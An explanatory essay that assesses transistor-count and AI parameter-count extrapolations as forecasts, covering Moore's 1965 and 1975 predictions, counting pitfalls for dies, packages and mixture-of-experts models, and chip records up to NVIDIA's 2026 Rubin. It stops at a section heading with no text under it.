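# Transistor counts and parameter counts as forecasts: how well the extrapolations have held

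## What do the two counts measure, and how does a trend become a forecast?

The usual measures of size in computing are the transistor count, which is the number of microscopic electrical switches on a chip, and the parameter count, which is the number of adjustable numbers in a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems. Both counts have grown by large multiples over many years, and people have long extrapolated that growth to make forecasts. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, did so for chips in 1965 and revised the rate in 1975. "Moore's law" now usually means the revised form, in which the number of transistors on a leading chip doubles about every two years. Since about 2018, forecasters have made similar extrapolations from the parameter counts of AI models. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) stresses that Moore's law is an observation about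 a long-term trend, not a law of nature. How far such an observation can support a forecast depends a good deal on what people have counted.

### Transistors, dies and packages

The Intel 4004 of 1971, the first general-purpose programmable processor on the market, held 2,300 transistors according to Intel. They were all on one die, a continuous piece of silicon cut from a larger disc called a wafer. For decades most processors had a single die, so the transistor count for the chip was also the count for the die. This is still true of the H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that AI companies use to train and run their models. NVIDIA (2022) reports that it has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 square millimetres, a transistor density of about 98 million per square millimetre. The 4004's die was 12 square millimetres, with about 190 transistors per square millimetre.

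A die cannot get much larger than the H100's, because the lithography machine that prints the circuit can expose only a limited area as one die. A magazine article on Readly (2024) puts this reticle limit at around 858 square millimetres. According to the same article, the manufacturing process for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU did not fit substantially more transistors into a given area, so the company joined two dies to reach 208 billion. A component made of one or more dies and sold as a single unit is called a package. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, is also a package of two dies at the reticle limit, with 336 billion transistors by NVIDIA's published count. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*, reported in July that Rubin was entering general availability, so it is fair to treat it as a 2026 product.

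AMD's rival to Rubin, the MI455X, is a similar package. AMD lists 320 billion transistors for it. Jon Peddie Research describes it as eight computing dies made with one manufacturing process and two dies for cache and data traffic made with another, so no single transistor density describes the whole package.

Published counts also depend on what the maker chooses to include. One NVIDIA board with a stated six trillion transistors has four GPU dies and a central processor. PC Gamer pointed out that even at a generous 200 billion transistors per die, reaching six trillion would take thirty dies. Memory seems to account for the difference. Wccftech reports that the memory stacks inside each Rubin package hold a further 2.5 trillion transistors, which brings the total for two packages to about 5.7 trillion, excluding the central processor.

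Counts for older chips have the same problem on a smaller scale. Most sources give Intel's 8086 processor 29,000 transistors. Shirriff (2023), in *Counting the transistors in the 8086 processor*, counted each one from photographs of the die and found 19,618. The larger number includes every possible transistor site in the chip's read-only memory and logic arrays, even the empty ones. Shirriff sees some merit in the larger number, because empty sites also take up area and the total number of sites stays the same when engineers change the stored code. Still, the two figures differ by a factor of 1.48, equal to a little over a year of growth at Moore's pace.

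Mixing counting methods distorts growth estimates most over short spans. AnandTech, a hardware review site, found two correct transistor counts for Intel's Sandy Bridge. The circuit diagram has 995 million and the silicon has 1.16 billion, because the layout sometimes uses several transistors where the diagram has one. Its successor, Ivy Bridge, had 1.4 billion on the silicon, so the count grew by about 21 percent, but using the diagram's 995 million as the starting point would give 41 percent. Sometimes a published count is also wrong. AnandTech's *AMD Revises Bulldozer Transistor Count* reports that AMD corrected one processor's count from 2 billion to 1.2 billion, a change the site had no explanation for.

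### Parameters, tokens and training compute

Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of AI models, defines parameters as a network's learnable weights and biases. A weight sets how strongly one unit of the network affects another, so a layer that connects 1,024 units to 4,096 has 1,024 × 4,096 weights, or about 4.2 million. Anyone with a full description of a model can calculate its parameter count by adding up its layers. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, does this for the original 2017 transformer, the design from which current language models descend, and gets about 210 million parameters, compared with the published figure of 213 million.

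Training repeatedly adjusts the values of a model's parameters to reduce its errors on a body of data. For a language model, the data comes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP). For transformer language models Epoch AI uses a rule of thumb:

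training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. (If the developer goes through the data more than once, the tokens count each time.) Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI also estimated the figure from the hours that Meta's chips ran, assuming 40 percent of their peak speed, and got 7.7 × 10^23, which is reasonably close.

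The rule must be applied carefully to a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mixtral 8x7B as an example. Each layer of the model has eight parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks two of them for each token. Mixtral stores 47 billion parameters in total, but only 13 billion are active for any one token. These totals imply that each expert has about 5.7 billion parameters across all layers, and that the parts every token passes through have about 1.7 billion. The guide gives rounder figures for the parts, which add up to slightly more than 13 billion. Computation depends on the active parameters, while memory depends on the total, because any expert may be needed for the next token.

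The gap is much wider for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. The rule must use the active count, which gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total would overstate the training compute by a factor of 33. Memory use, however, depends on the total count. DeepSeek stores the experts in a four-bit format, or half a byte per parameter, and at that rate 1.6 trillion parameters fill 800 gigabytes. A Rubin package has 288 gigabytes, so at least three are needed to hold the model.

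Comparing models by total parameters and by active parameters can give opposite results. Llama 2-70B uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 23 times as many in total but uses fewer per token, 49 billion against 70 billion. The active share also varies between models, so a trend line that mixes the two counts does not measure any one quantity. Mixtral uses 28 percent of its parameters per token and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 3 percent, while *Kimi K3* (2026), the paper on another large Chinese model, gives 104 billion active out of 2.8 trillion, or just under 4 percent.

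The data are also incomplete. Epoch AI's database has a parameter count for 64 percent of its 3,731 models and a training compute figure for 38 percent. Even estimates labelled "Confident", its most trusted category, can be off by a factor of three either way.

### The doubling formula

If a count doubles at regular intervals, three numbers describe its whole course: the starting count N0, the starting date t0, and the doubling time T. The count at a later date t is

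N(t) = N0 × 2^((t − t0)/T)

The exponent is the number of doublings that fit between the two dates. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, log2 N(t) = log2 N0 + (t − t0)/T, whose slope is one doubling per T years. This is why charts of Moore's law have a logarithmic axis. The trend becomes a forecast when someone extends the line past the last data point. Doing so adds one assumption, that T will stay the same, and nothing in the formula implies that it will.

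The 4004 had 2,300 transistors in 1971. If that count doubles every two years, it doubles 27.5 times by 2026 and reaches about 437 billion. People often quote Moore's law with a doubling time of 18 months instead, which gives 36.7 doublings and about 250 trillion transistors. The two versions imply annual growth of 41 percent and 59 percent, and over 55 years that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 600.

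Rubin has 336 billion transistors, which is 146 million times 2,300. We can rearrange the formula to find the doubling time that the two chips imply. Growth of that size takes 27.1 doublings, and 55 years divided by 27.1 is 2.03 years.

Over such a long period, the doubling time doesn't depend much on the choice of chips. AMD's MI455X also gives 2.03 years, and counting only one of Rubin's two dies gives 2.11. Including the memory stacks has a larger effect, lowering the doubling time to 1.82 years, but the comparison is better without them because the 4004's count of 2,300 covers only the processor. Intel sold the 4004 in a set of four chips, with the memory on separate ones.

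The calculation uses only the first and last points, so it cannot show whether growth was steady in between. The points in the middle depend heavily on which chip counts as "leading". For 2010, the two-year line gives 1.7 billion transistors. Intel's history page lists a Core processor with 560 million for that year, a third of the forecast, but Intel's largest server chip that year had 2.3 billion, well above the forecast.

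### Two ways to measure a miss

One measure of a forecast's error is the factor by which it missed: the forecast count divided by the actual count, or the reverse if the forecast was too low. The other is time. Take a particular count, find the date at which the forecast put it, and see how many years earlier or later it arrived. For the 4004 line, scored against Rubin, the results are these:

| Doubling time | Forecast for 2026 | Factor | Date forecast for 336 billion | Error in time |
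|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 437 billion | 1.3 too high | 2025.2 | 0.8 years late |
| 18 months | 250 trillion | about 750 too high | 2011.7 | 14.3 years late |

"Late" means that the chip came later than forecast. For an extended trend, the error in years equals T × log2(factor), where T is the doubling time in the forecast. Both measures are still worth giving because the same miss can seem large in one and small in the other. With a doubling time of two years, a 30 percent overshoot is equivalent to a delay of nine months, which sounds like a much better result for a forecast spanning half a century. The conversion depends on the speed of the trend, so an error of a factor of two equals two years on Moore's law but only six months on a quantity that doubles every six months.

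### Trends, roadmaps and scaling laws

Some forecasts about chips or models come from company roadmaps, which state what a company intends to build and when, rather than from extending a count over time. The company knows things that outsiders don't and has some power to make its roadmap come true, but it can also drop the plan. NVIDIA announced a version of Rubin with four GPU dies, which would hold about 670 billion transistors at the same count per die. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) relays unofficial reports that NVIDIA has cancelled the four-die package over technical problems. If those reports are right, the failure counts against NVIDIA's plan but does not show that the industry's trend has changed, since another company may reach the same count on time.

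A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's error from its parameters, training data or training compute. Epoch AI notes that such laws can predict how scores on standard tests improve as developers add compute within one family of models, but that the predictions get worse when the models differ in design or data. The formula doesn't include time, so it can predict what a model of a given size would achieve but not whether or when anyone will build one.

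The Korean model A.X K1 is an example of how developers choose a model's size to fit a fixed amount of compute. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the developers had about four months and a set compute budget, and within those limits they balanced model size against the number of training tokens. They settled on 519 billion total parameters, 33 billion of them active. The budget and deadline were those of a government-funded project, and could not have been derived from a formula relating size to performance.

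A scaling law alone can be wrong about amounts but not about timing, because it doesn't include dates. Turning it into a dated forecast also requires forecasting how much compute developers will have in a given year, usually by extending a trend. Either the scaling law or the trend can be accurate while the other is badly off.

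## How accurate were Gordon Moore's own forecasts?

In 1965, Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year until 1975, a roughly thousandfold increase. His forecast for 1975 was about twice the actual number. In 1975, by then at Intel, he predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980. He was nearly right about the new rate, but the slowdown came sooner than he expected, so his counts for the 1980s were too high.

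### The argument of 1965

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) forecast how many components an integrated circuit would need for the lowest cost per component. These components, such as transistors, resistors and diodes, are made together on one piece of silicon. Adding more of them to a simple circuit made each one cheaper, because the circuit still needed the same silicon and package. But the yield, which is the share of circuits that work, fell as circuits grew, and past a certain size this outweighed the saving. The cost per component was lowest at about 10 components in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. Moore expected the minimum to be at about 1,000 components by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965.

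Many customers thought poor yields would keep integrated circuits expensive. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalled their reasoning: if one transistor in five works, a circuit of eight transistors works with probability 0.2^8, or about one time in 400,000. This calculation assumes that transistors fail independently, but ordinary integrated circuits already had yields comparable to those of single transistors, as Moore pointed out in 1965.

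Moore based the figure for 1975 on a chart of actual chips. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) explained that costs rose very steeply beyond the bottom of the U, so the most complex chip available at any time would not be far above the cheapest size. He could therefore use the most complex chips to track that size. Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, used a sketch in Moore's handwriting to work out which chips the chart's five points probably were, and EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* gives the component counts. These are 1 in 1959 (a single transistor), 7 in 1962, probably 18 in 1963, 34 in 1964 and 58 in 1965. All five devices were Fairchild products, and the last was not yet on sale. A least-squares line through the logarithms of the counts rises by 1.00 doublings a year, or 1.01 without the 1959 transistor.

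Moore extended his chart's line of yearly doublings from 1965 to 1975. Starting from one component in 1959, sixteen doublings give 65,536, or roughly the 65,000 in his paper. Microprocessor Report (2004) objected that 50 components doubling yearly from 1965 would reach 1,600 by 1970, not 1,000, and 51,200 by 1975, not 65,000. The 65,000 fits the line on the chart, which passes through 64 components in 1965, but the 1,000 is below the 2,048 that the line reaches in 1970. Moore took the 1,000 from his cost curves, which imply a doubling about every 14 months and would have given only 20,000 components by 1975.

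Moore also checked whether such a chip was physically possible. Manufacturers could already place components two-thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch. At that density, 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch if the wiring took up no extra space, and wafers were already an inch or more across. He saw no fundamental obstacle to better yields either.

Still, Moore did not expect the forecast to be precise. His main aim was to persuade customers that integrated circuits would become cheap. By his own account, he also misjudged other people's forecasts. At a conference in 1964, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that in about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates (small circuits that each perform one logical operation) a year. Moore found this perceptive. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on a single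 wafer, which Moore thought ridiculous. The industry achieved what Knowles predicted, while Haggerty's number was far too low. Moore later noticed that the predictions made no sense together, because they implied that the whole industry would use only 3,000 wafers a year. At the $10 per wafer that a third panelist predicted, its annual manufacturing costs would be $30,000.

### How close did the chips of 1975 come?

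When Moore revisited his forecast in 1975, the most complex chip on his updated chart was a 16,384-bit Intel memory. It was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which stores bits as electric charge and moves them from one electrode to the next. Moore counted two components per bit, which gives about 32,000, half the number he had forecast. At one doubling a year, that is a year behind the forecast. In a public conversation transcribed in Microprocessor Report (2005), Moore likewise said he had predicted ten doublings and "we only got nine", which works out to one every 13 months.

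Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, is more critical, pointing out that Moore plotted the CCD at about 32,000 components but then did his calculations as if it had 64,000. Intel also stopped making the chip after a few months. The short production run doesn't affect the score much, because Intel introduced another memory chip of the same capacity that year, the 2116 DRAM. Tuomi puts its contents at slightly more than 16,384 transistors and about 16,384 capacitors, so it also had around 33,000 components. Moore's forecast was for components, which include capacitors. Counting only transistors, as people now do, would make it look four times too high.

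Tuomi's other objection, that Moore changed what he was measuring, is harder to answer. In 1965 Moore forecast the number of components per chip that would give the lowest cost per component, but in 1975 he plotted the most complex chips available. The steepness of the cost curve gives some reason to treat the two counts as close. If the lowest-cost count was somewhat smaller, though, the original forecast missed by more than a factor of two.

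### The revision of 1975

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth since 1959 into three causes and asked how long each could continue.

| Cause | Growth, 1959–1975 | Doublings | Moore's expectation in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger die area | 20 times | 4.3 | Same rate for several years |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 times | 5.0 | Same rate for the near future |
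| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 times | 6.6 | At most another factor of four |

Larger dies and finer lines together account for a factor of 640. Moore took the total growth to be about 64,000 and attributed the remaining factor of 100 to cleverness. Because he calculated cleverness as a remainder, any error in the total changes it proportionally. The CCD actually had 32,000 components, which reduces the contribution of cleverness to a factor of about 50.

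Cleverness mostly meant wasting less space. Early chips used much of their surface for wiring and for the structures that isolated components from one another, and engineers had steadily reduced both. In a CCD the working parts sit side by side, with no contacts inside the array, so there was little left to remove. Without further gains of this kind, the count could keep growing only through larger dies and finer lines.

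Those two causes had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore rounded this to two years. He attributed half of all progress to cleverness and so halved the rate, although he said in 1995 that the other two causes had contributed about 60 percent. He had thought the data too rough to distinguish 60 percent from half. At the 2005 event he put the actual doubling time since 1975 at about 21 months, so his unrounded figures would have predicted the rate almost exactly.

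Moore got the timing of the slowdown wrong because, as he wrote in 2006, "I knew too much." He knew that Intel was almost ready to announce a 64-kilobit CCD memory and was working on a 256-kilobit version. He expected these chips to keep the industry doubling every year for a while, so he allowed five years for the change to the slower rate.

Neither chip reached the market. Around that time, engineers discovered that memory chips were losing bits at random because of alpha particles, a form of radiation, coming from the packaging material. A particle passing through silicon releases enough charge to destroy stored bits. DRAMs had the problem too, but CCDs were especially sensitive to it, for the same reason they work well as image sensors in cameras. Intel used its CCDs to study the errors in DRAMs and never sold another CCD memory after its first.

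Growth slowed at once, rather than around 1980 as Moore had forecast in 1975. According to Tuomi, Intel's first 64-kilobit chip of any kind came in 1979, so memory capacity had taken four years to double twice. If Moore had forecast yearly doubling until 1980 and doubling every two years after that, his forecast would have been 5.7 times too high, because five years of yearly doubling produce 2.5 more doublings than five years at the two-year rate. He drew a more gradual change and expected "several million components" by 1985. Doubling every two years from 32,000 in 1975 would have given about one million.

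Moore's reasoning for the new rate held up well. When he reviewed it in 1995, line widths had stayed almost exactly on their earlier trend, and die area had grown only slightly more slowly than before. These two results are better evidence for his reasoning than a match in the total count, which could have come from two errors cancelling out.

Some of Moore's other predictions were less accurate. In 1975 he expected wafers to keep growing about as fast as dies, and a colleague later told him that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. The wafers he described in 2006 were 300 millimetres across, or about 12 inches. In 1995 he could not see how conventional optics would print lines finer than 0.18 micrometres, although he admitted that he and others in the industry had once said the same about one micrometre. By 2006 he was describing a 0.09-micrometre process entering production.

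### Where the 18-month version came from

Neither of Moore's forecasts used a doubling time of 18 months. The best account of that number comes from Dave House, a former Intel manager who hosted the 2005 event. According to House, in Microprocessor Report's transcript, doubling transistors every two years let processor performance double about every 18 months. Intel promoted the performance figure because it was more useful for selling processors, particularly while competing with makers of a rival type of processor. People then confused the two and began to say that transistor counts doubled every 18 months. House said he had always presented the 18-month figure as a corollary to Moore's law, and Moore credited him with it.

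A year earlier, Microprocessor Report had given a different explanation, that people had split the difference between 12 and 24 months. House's account is more convincing because he took part in the events and explains what the number measured. The dates are less clear, since Tuomi finds the 18-month figure applied to transistors in the 1980s and to processor power only at the beginning of the 1990s, the reverse of the order House remembered. In either case, using 18 months to forecast transistor counts applies a performance figure to a different quantity.

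### Did people fit the law to the data afterwards?

Ethan Mollick, then a doctoral student at MIT's business school, argued in 2006 that Moore's law seems accurate because its meaning changed as the industry did. It began as a statement about the cheapest chips and became one about the most complex. By the early 1980s people took it as a rule about DRAMs, and later they also applied it to processors and their speed. Mollick saw these as separate laws, each replacing the last. In his view, the doubling time for the period after 1975 became "Moore's law" only after the industry had settled into it.

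Mollick also questioned Moore's choice of chips. Moore's 1975 chart has a gap between 1965 and 1968, and Mollick argued that the missing chips would have fallen below the line. According to Tuomi, Moore made a similar point in 1979, when he wrote that the industry had not managed to produce chips of the maximum possible complexity in those years. Leaving them out made sense if the chart was meant to show the limit of what manufacturers could make. But in 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the chart in two widely read articles without explaining the omission, and Mollick thinks many readers took the chart for a record of uninterrupted growth.

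The chips that Laws identified weaken this criticism. They include one from 1966 with 125 components and one from 1967 with about 264, estimated from a photograph. Moore's line gives 128 and 256. Mollick could not find exact counts for those years and relied on Moore's remarks. However, a colleague of Moore's picked these two chips in 1967 to illustrate the trend for a talk, so they are good evidence that Fairchild could reach the line in those years but little evidence about typical chips.

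To measure the trend after 1975, Mollick fitted an exponential curve to the transistor density of 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Density doubled about every 26 months, and the curve explained 76 percent of the variation. (He gives the growth as 31 percent a year, which matches 26 months only as a continuous rate. With yearly compounding it would be 38 percent.) The 26-month figure doesn't show that Moore's two-year rate was too fast, because Moore forecast the number of components on a whole chip, which also grows when dies get larger and so should double faster than density. Mollick notes that a new generation of DRAM, with four times the capacity, typically arrived every two to three years, which means capacity doubled every 12 to 18 months.

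The charge that people fitted the law after the fact is strongest against the 18-month version, which people took from one quantity and applied to another. It also applies somewhat to the claim that the 1965 forecast came true, because that claim depends on judging the forecast by the most complex chips instead of the cheapest. In 1975 Moore wrote loosely that the new slope "might approximate" a doubling every two years, which could cover both 21 and 26 months. Over twenty years, doubling every 21 months produces 4.6 times as much growth as doubling every 26.

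But Moore published the two-year rate before growth slowed, along with his reason for expecting it. Mollick accepts this as a genuine forecast, but finds it less impressive because Moore could see from inside Intel that engineers were running out of ways to save space. Inside knowledge probably helped Moore foresee the slowdown. It also led him to move its predicted start back by five years, because he was counting on memory chips that Intel never sold.

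## How closely have chips followed two-year doubling since 1975, and why did the trend last?

Over 55 years transistor counts have doubled about every two years on average, but the pace has varied. Counts for the largest processors doubled every two years until 1989, every 1.6 years from then until 2006, and about every three years after that. Growth has also slowed for graphics chips, DRAM and flash memory. The count per package is still fairly close to the old trend in 2026, mainly because chip makers began selling two or more large dies as one product.

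### The record from 1971 to 2026

The last column of this table gives each chip's transistor count divided by the count expected from doubling every two years, starting with the 4004. Every chip is a single die except Blackwell and Rubin, which have two large dies each.

| Year | Chip | Transistors | Per square millimetre | Count ÷ two-year line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,300 | 190 | 1.0 |
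| 1978 | Intel 8086 | 29,000 | 880 | 1.1 |
| 1985 | Intel 80386 | 275,000 | 2,600 | 0.9 |
| 1989 | Intel 80486 | 1.18 million | 6,800 | 1.0 |
| 1993 | Intel Pentium | 3.1 million | 10,500 | 0.7 |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium 4 | 42 million | 194,000 | 0.8 |
| 2006 | Intel Itanium 2, dual-core | 1.7 billion | 2.9 million | 4.0 |
| 2010 | NVIDIA GF100 | 3.2 billion | 6.1 million | 1.9 |
| 2012 | NVIDIA GK110 | 7.1 billion | 12.6 million | 2.1 |
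| 2017 | NVIDIA V100 | 21.1 billion | 25.9 million | 1.1 |
| 2020 | NVIDIA A100 | 54.2 billion | 65.6 million | 1.0 |
| 2022 | NVIDIA H100 | 80 billion | 98 million | 0.7 |
| 2024 | NVIDIA Blackwell | 208 billion | – | 1.0 (one die: 0.5) |
| 2026 | NVIDIA Rubin | 336 billion | – | 0.8 (one die: 0.4) |

The 80486 and the A100, released 31 years apart, are both almost exactly on the two-year doubling line. Between them, the largest chips were well ahead of it. The Itanium 2 had four times the forecast count, so it came four years early. Rubin is less than a year late if the whole package is counted, but nearly three years late if only one of its dies is counted.

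The slowdown is easier to see when the record is split by type of chip:

| Type | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, largest die | 1971–1989 | 2.0 years |
| | 1989–2006 | 1.6 years |
| | 2006–2023 | 3.0 years |
| Graphics chips, largest die | 1995–2010 | 1.3 years |
| | 2010–2022 | 2.6 years |
| | 2022–2026 | 3.7 years |
| DRAM, bits per die | 1975–1992 | 1.7 years |
| | 1992–2026 | 3.2 years |
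| Flash, transistors per die | 1989–2005 | 1.3 years |
| | 2005–2022 | 4.0 years |

Each figure compares only the first and last chips of its period, so a different choice of chip would change it by a few tenths of a year. The last processor in the table is Apple's M3 Max of 2023, with 92 billion transistors on one die. Dates for memory chips are less certain because makers often announce a new capacity well before they sell it.

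Transistor counts on graphics chips grew so fast at first partly because the chips started small. NVIDIA's first, in 1995, had a die of 90 square millimetres, and the GF100, 15 years later, had a die of 526 square millimetres. The extra area accounts for about 2.5 of the 11.6 doublings in transistor count over that period. Designers could not repeat that gain, because by 2017 the V100's die was already 815 square millimetres, close to the reticle limit.

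DRAM has fallen furthest behind. According to Mujtaba, each of Rubin's memory stacks has twelve 3-gigabyte dies, or 24 gigabits per die. If DRAM had doubled every two years from the 16-kilobit chip of 1975, a die would now hold about 30 times as much. Dies made for stacking give up some area to vertical connections, but far too little to explain the gap. DRAM uses one transistor per bit, which accounts for the 2.5 trillion transistors that Wccftech reports for Rubin's memory.

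Flash makers got around the limits on area by stacking memory cells in layers. A Micron flash die from 2022 has 232 layers and about 333 billion transistors, 1.7 times what two-year doubling from the 1975 DRAM would give. It has 4.9 billion transistors per square millimetre, but each layer has only 21 million per square millimetre, less than a quarter of the H100's density. Each transistor also stores three bits, so flash capacity has grown faster than the transistor count.

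### Records, typical chips and density

A chip can set a transistor-count record largely because of its cache, the fast memory on a processor die. Cache normally takes six transistors per bit, and engineers can add more of it by repeating the same small circuit. Intel's largest Itanium 2 in 2004 had 592 million transistors and a 9-megabyte cache. The cache alone needed about 450 million transistors to store its bits, or three-quarters of the chip's transistors. Much of the lead over the two-year line in the 2000s therefore came from server processors with very large caches and few buyers.

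Typical chips can have far fewer transistors than record chips, but their counts can still grow as fast. In 2010 Intel sold an Atom processor with 123 million transistors and a server chip with 2.3 billion, a gap equal to more than eight years of growth at two-year doubling. The median count rose from 800,000 among four well-known processors of 1989 to about 1.2 billion among eight from 2010, doubling every 2.0 years. The largest count doubled every 1.9 years between the same two groups. The samples are small and not random, but they give no sign that the trend before 2010 was confined to record chips.

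Intel's desktop processors did fall behind afterwards. A quad-core Core i7 had 731 million transistors in 2008, and its 2015 counterpart had 1.75 billion, a doubling every 5.6 years. Over the same period, transistor density doubled every three years. Intel used much of that gain to shrink the die from 263 to 122 square millimetres, which lets more chips fit on a wafer. A forecast of these chips' transistor counts based on density would have been much too high, even if it had predicted the manufacturing process accurately.

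Density is also a flawed measure, because it depends on the circuit as well as the process. In 2022, NVIDIA released two large chips made on the same family of 4-nanometre processes. The H100, for data centres, had 98 million transistors per square millimetre, and the AD102, for gaming, had 125 million. A trend line that started with a data-centre chip and ended with a gaming chip would include a 28 percent increase unrelated to time.

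### From the H100 to Rubin

NVIDIA's recent chips show most clearly how the doubling time depends on whether transistors are counted per package or per die. From the H100 to Rubin, the count per package rose 4.2 times, doubling every 1.9 years, while the count per large die rose only 2.1 times, doubling every 3.7 years.

| Step | Growth per package | Doubling time | Growth per die | Doubling time |
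|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) to Blackwell (2024) | 2.6 times | 1.5 years | 1.3 times | 5.3 years |
| Blackwell (2024) to Rubin (2026) | 1.6 times | 2.9 years | 1.6 times | 2.9 years |
| Whole period | 4.2 times | 1.9 years | 2.1 times | 3.7 years |

NVIDIA's transistor count per package kept to Moore's pace because the company went from one die to two in 2024, which doubled the count once. Rubin also has two dies, so from Blackwell to Rubin the count per package grew no faster than the count per die. The transistor count of AMD's accelerators grew at a similar rate, from 153 billion in 2023 to 320 billion in 2026, or a doubling every 2.8 years.

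Counting in whole calendar years makes these doubling times slightly too long. NVIDIA announced the H100 in March 2022, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) dates Rubin's announcement to 5 January 2026. Between those dates, transistor counts doubled every 1.8 years per package and every 3.5 years per die.

The per-die figure also assumes that all 336 billion transistors are on the two large dies, but some may be elsewhere in the package. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes two smaller dies, called chiplets, that handle input and output. One connects Rubin to its central processor and the other to the rest of the rack. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the article, noted when it first covered Rubin's design that moving these circuits off the large dies leaves more room there for computing. HWCooling later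 inferred the same layout from photographs. NVIDIA doesn't break down the total by die.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the total includes the chiplets. Vera, the central processor that NVIDIA sells with Rubin, has one computing die at the reticle limit, plus chiplets for memory control and input-output. Chu and colleagues give it 227 billion transistors. Fitting them all on the computing die would require about 265 million per square millimetre, whereas Apple's A17 phone chip, also made on a 3-nanometre process, has 183 million. Vera's count therefore almost certainly includes its chiplets, and NVIDIA probably counted Rubin the same way.

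If so, each of Rubin's computing dies has at most 168 billion transistors. If the chiplets held 5 percent of the total, for example, each computing die would have about 160 billion, and the doubling time since the H100 would be 4.0 years instead of 3.7. But the H100's 80 billion transistors include its own input-output circuits, so dividing Rubin's full total by two is a fair way to compare the same set of functions, even though the result overstates the count for a single computing die.

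Counting larger units soon makes the comparison meaningless. SiliconANGLE reports that NVIDIA gives a count of 220 trillion transistors for a whole rack of Rubin GPUs. The GPUs' memory accounts for 180 trillion of these, the 72 GPU packages for about 24 trillion, and the 36 central processors for 8 trillion, so the total mostly depends on how much memory the rack has.

### Where density slowed

Apple's phone chips show changes in density more clearly than most chips do, because their purpose and size have changed little. The A7 of 2013 had about a billion transistors on 102 square millimetres, and the A17 of 2023 had 19 billion on 104. Nearly all of that growth came from density, which doubled every 2.4 years on average. It doubled every 1.9 years up to the A14 of 2020, then rose by only 36 percent over the next three years, a pace at which doubling would take 6.7 years.

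Some forecasts from the faster period were accurate. In 2015 IBM demonstrated test chips made with a 7-nanometre process, which it expected to give about four times the density of the 14-nanometre chips of the day. Apple's phone chips went from about 21 million transistors per square millimetre in 2015 to 83 million in 2018, when they moved to 7 nanometres. That was an almost exactly fourfold increase, although the Taiwanese company TSMC made the 7-nanometre chips, rather than IBM.

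Intel, which had led the industry for decades, also fell behind schedule with its 10-nanometre process. It had introduced its 32-, 22- and 14-nanometre processes in 2010, 2012 and 2014, and planned the 10-nanometre one for 2016. In July 2015 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, postponed it to 2017 and said that the interval between processes was now closer to two and a half years than two. He cited Moore's 1975 revision as a precedent for slowing down. Intel did not ship 10-nanometre chips in volume until 2019, and was still releasing new desktop processors on its 14-nanometre process in 2021.

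Intel planned to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into a given area in one step. If this had taken two years, density would have doubled every 1.4 years, faster than Moore's law, but it took five, which works out to a doubling every 3.5 years. Because TSMC had reached a comparable density in 2018, the delay hurt Intel's position more than it hurt the industry's trend.

The memory cells used in cache have also almost stopped shrinking, which limits every manufacturer. The smallest such cell covers 0.021 square micrometres in both TSMC's 5-nanometre process and the main version of its 3-nanometre process, although logic transistors are about 1.6 times as dense in the newer process. If logic takes up half of a chip and nothing else shrinks, the new chip needs 0.5/1.6 + 0.5, or 81 percent, of the old area, so overall density rises by only 23 percent.

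Process names obscure this slowdown because they no longer refer even roughly to a length on the chip, as they once did. On a "3-nanometre" process, the closest parallel wires are more than 20 nanometres apart, centre to centre. In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its 10-nanometre process "Intel 7" without changing any dimension to match. If the names were lengths, going from 5 to 3 nanometres would multiply density by (5/3)², or about 2.8, but the density of Apple's chips rose by a factor of 1.4.

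The newest figures show no return to the old pace. Published numbers for Qualcomm's 2025 phone chip conflict, implying either 160 or 190 million transistors per square millimetre. Neither is much different from the A17's 183 million, even though the Qualcomm chip is made with a later 3-nanometre process. TSMC, which began volume production of its 2-nanometre process at the end of 2025, says the process increases chip density by about 15 percent over the previous one. At that rate, doubling would take five generations. Cache cells did start shrinking again, so roughly a tenth more memory fits in the same area.

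Rubin looks better, with a little over 200 million transistors per square millimetre, about twice the H100's density. This assumes that all its transistors are on two dies of about 800 square millimetres, the size HWCooling gives. But NVIDIA skipped a process generation by keeping Blackwell on a 4-nanometre process, so two years of Rubin's gain is catching up.

### Why the trend lasted

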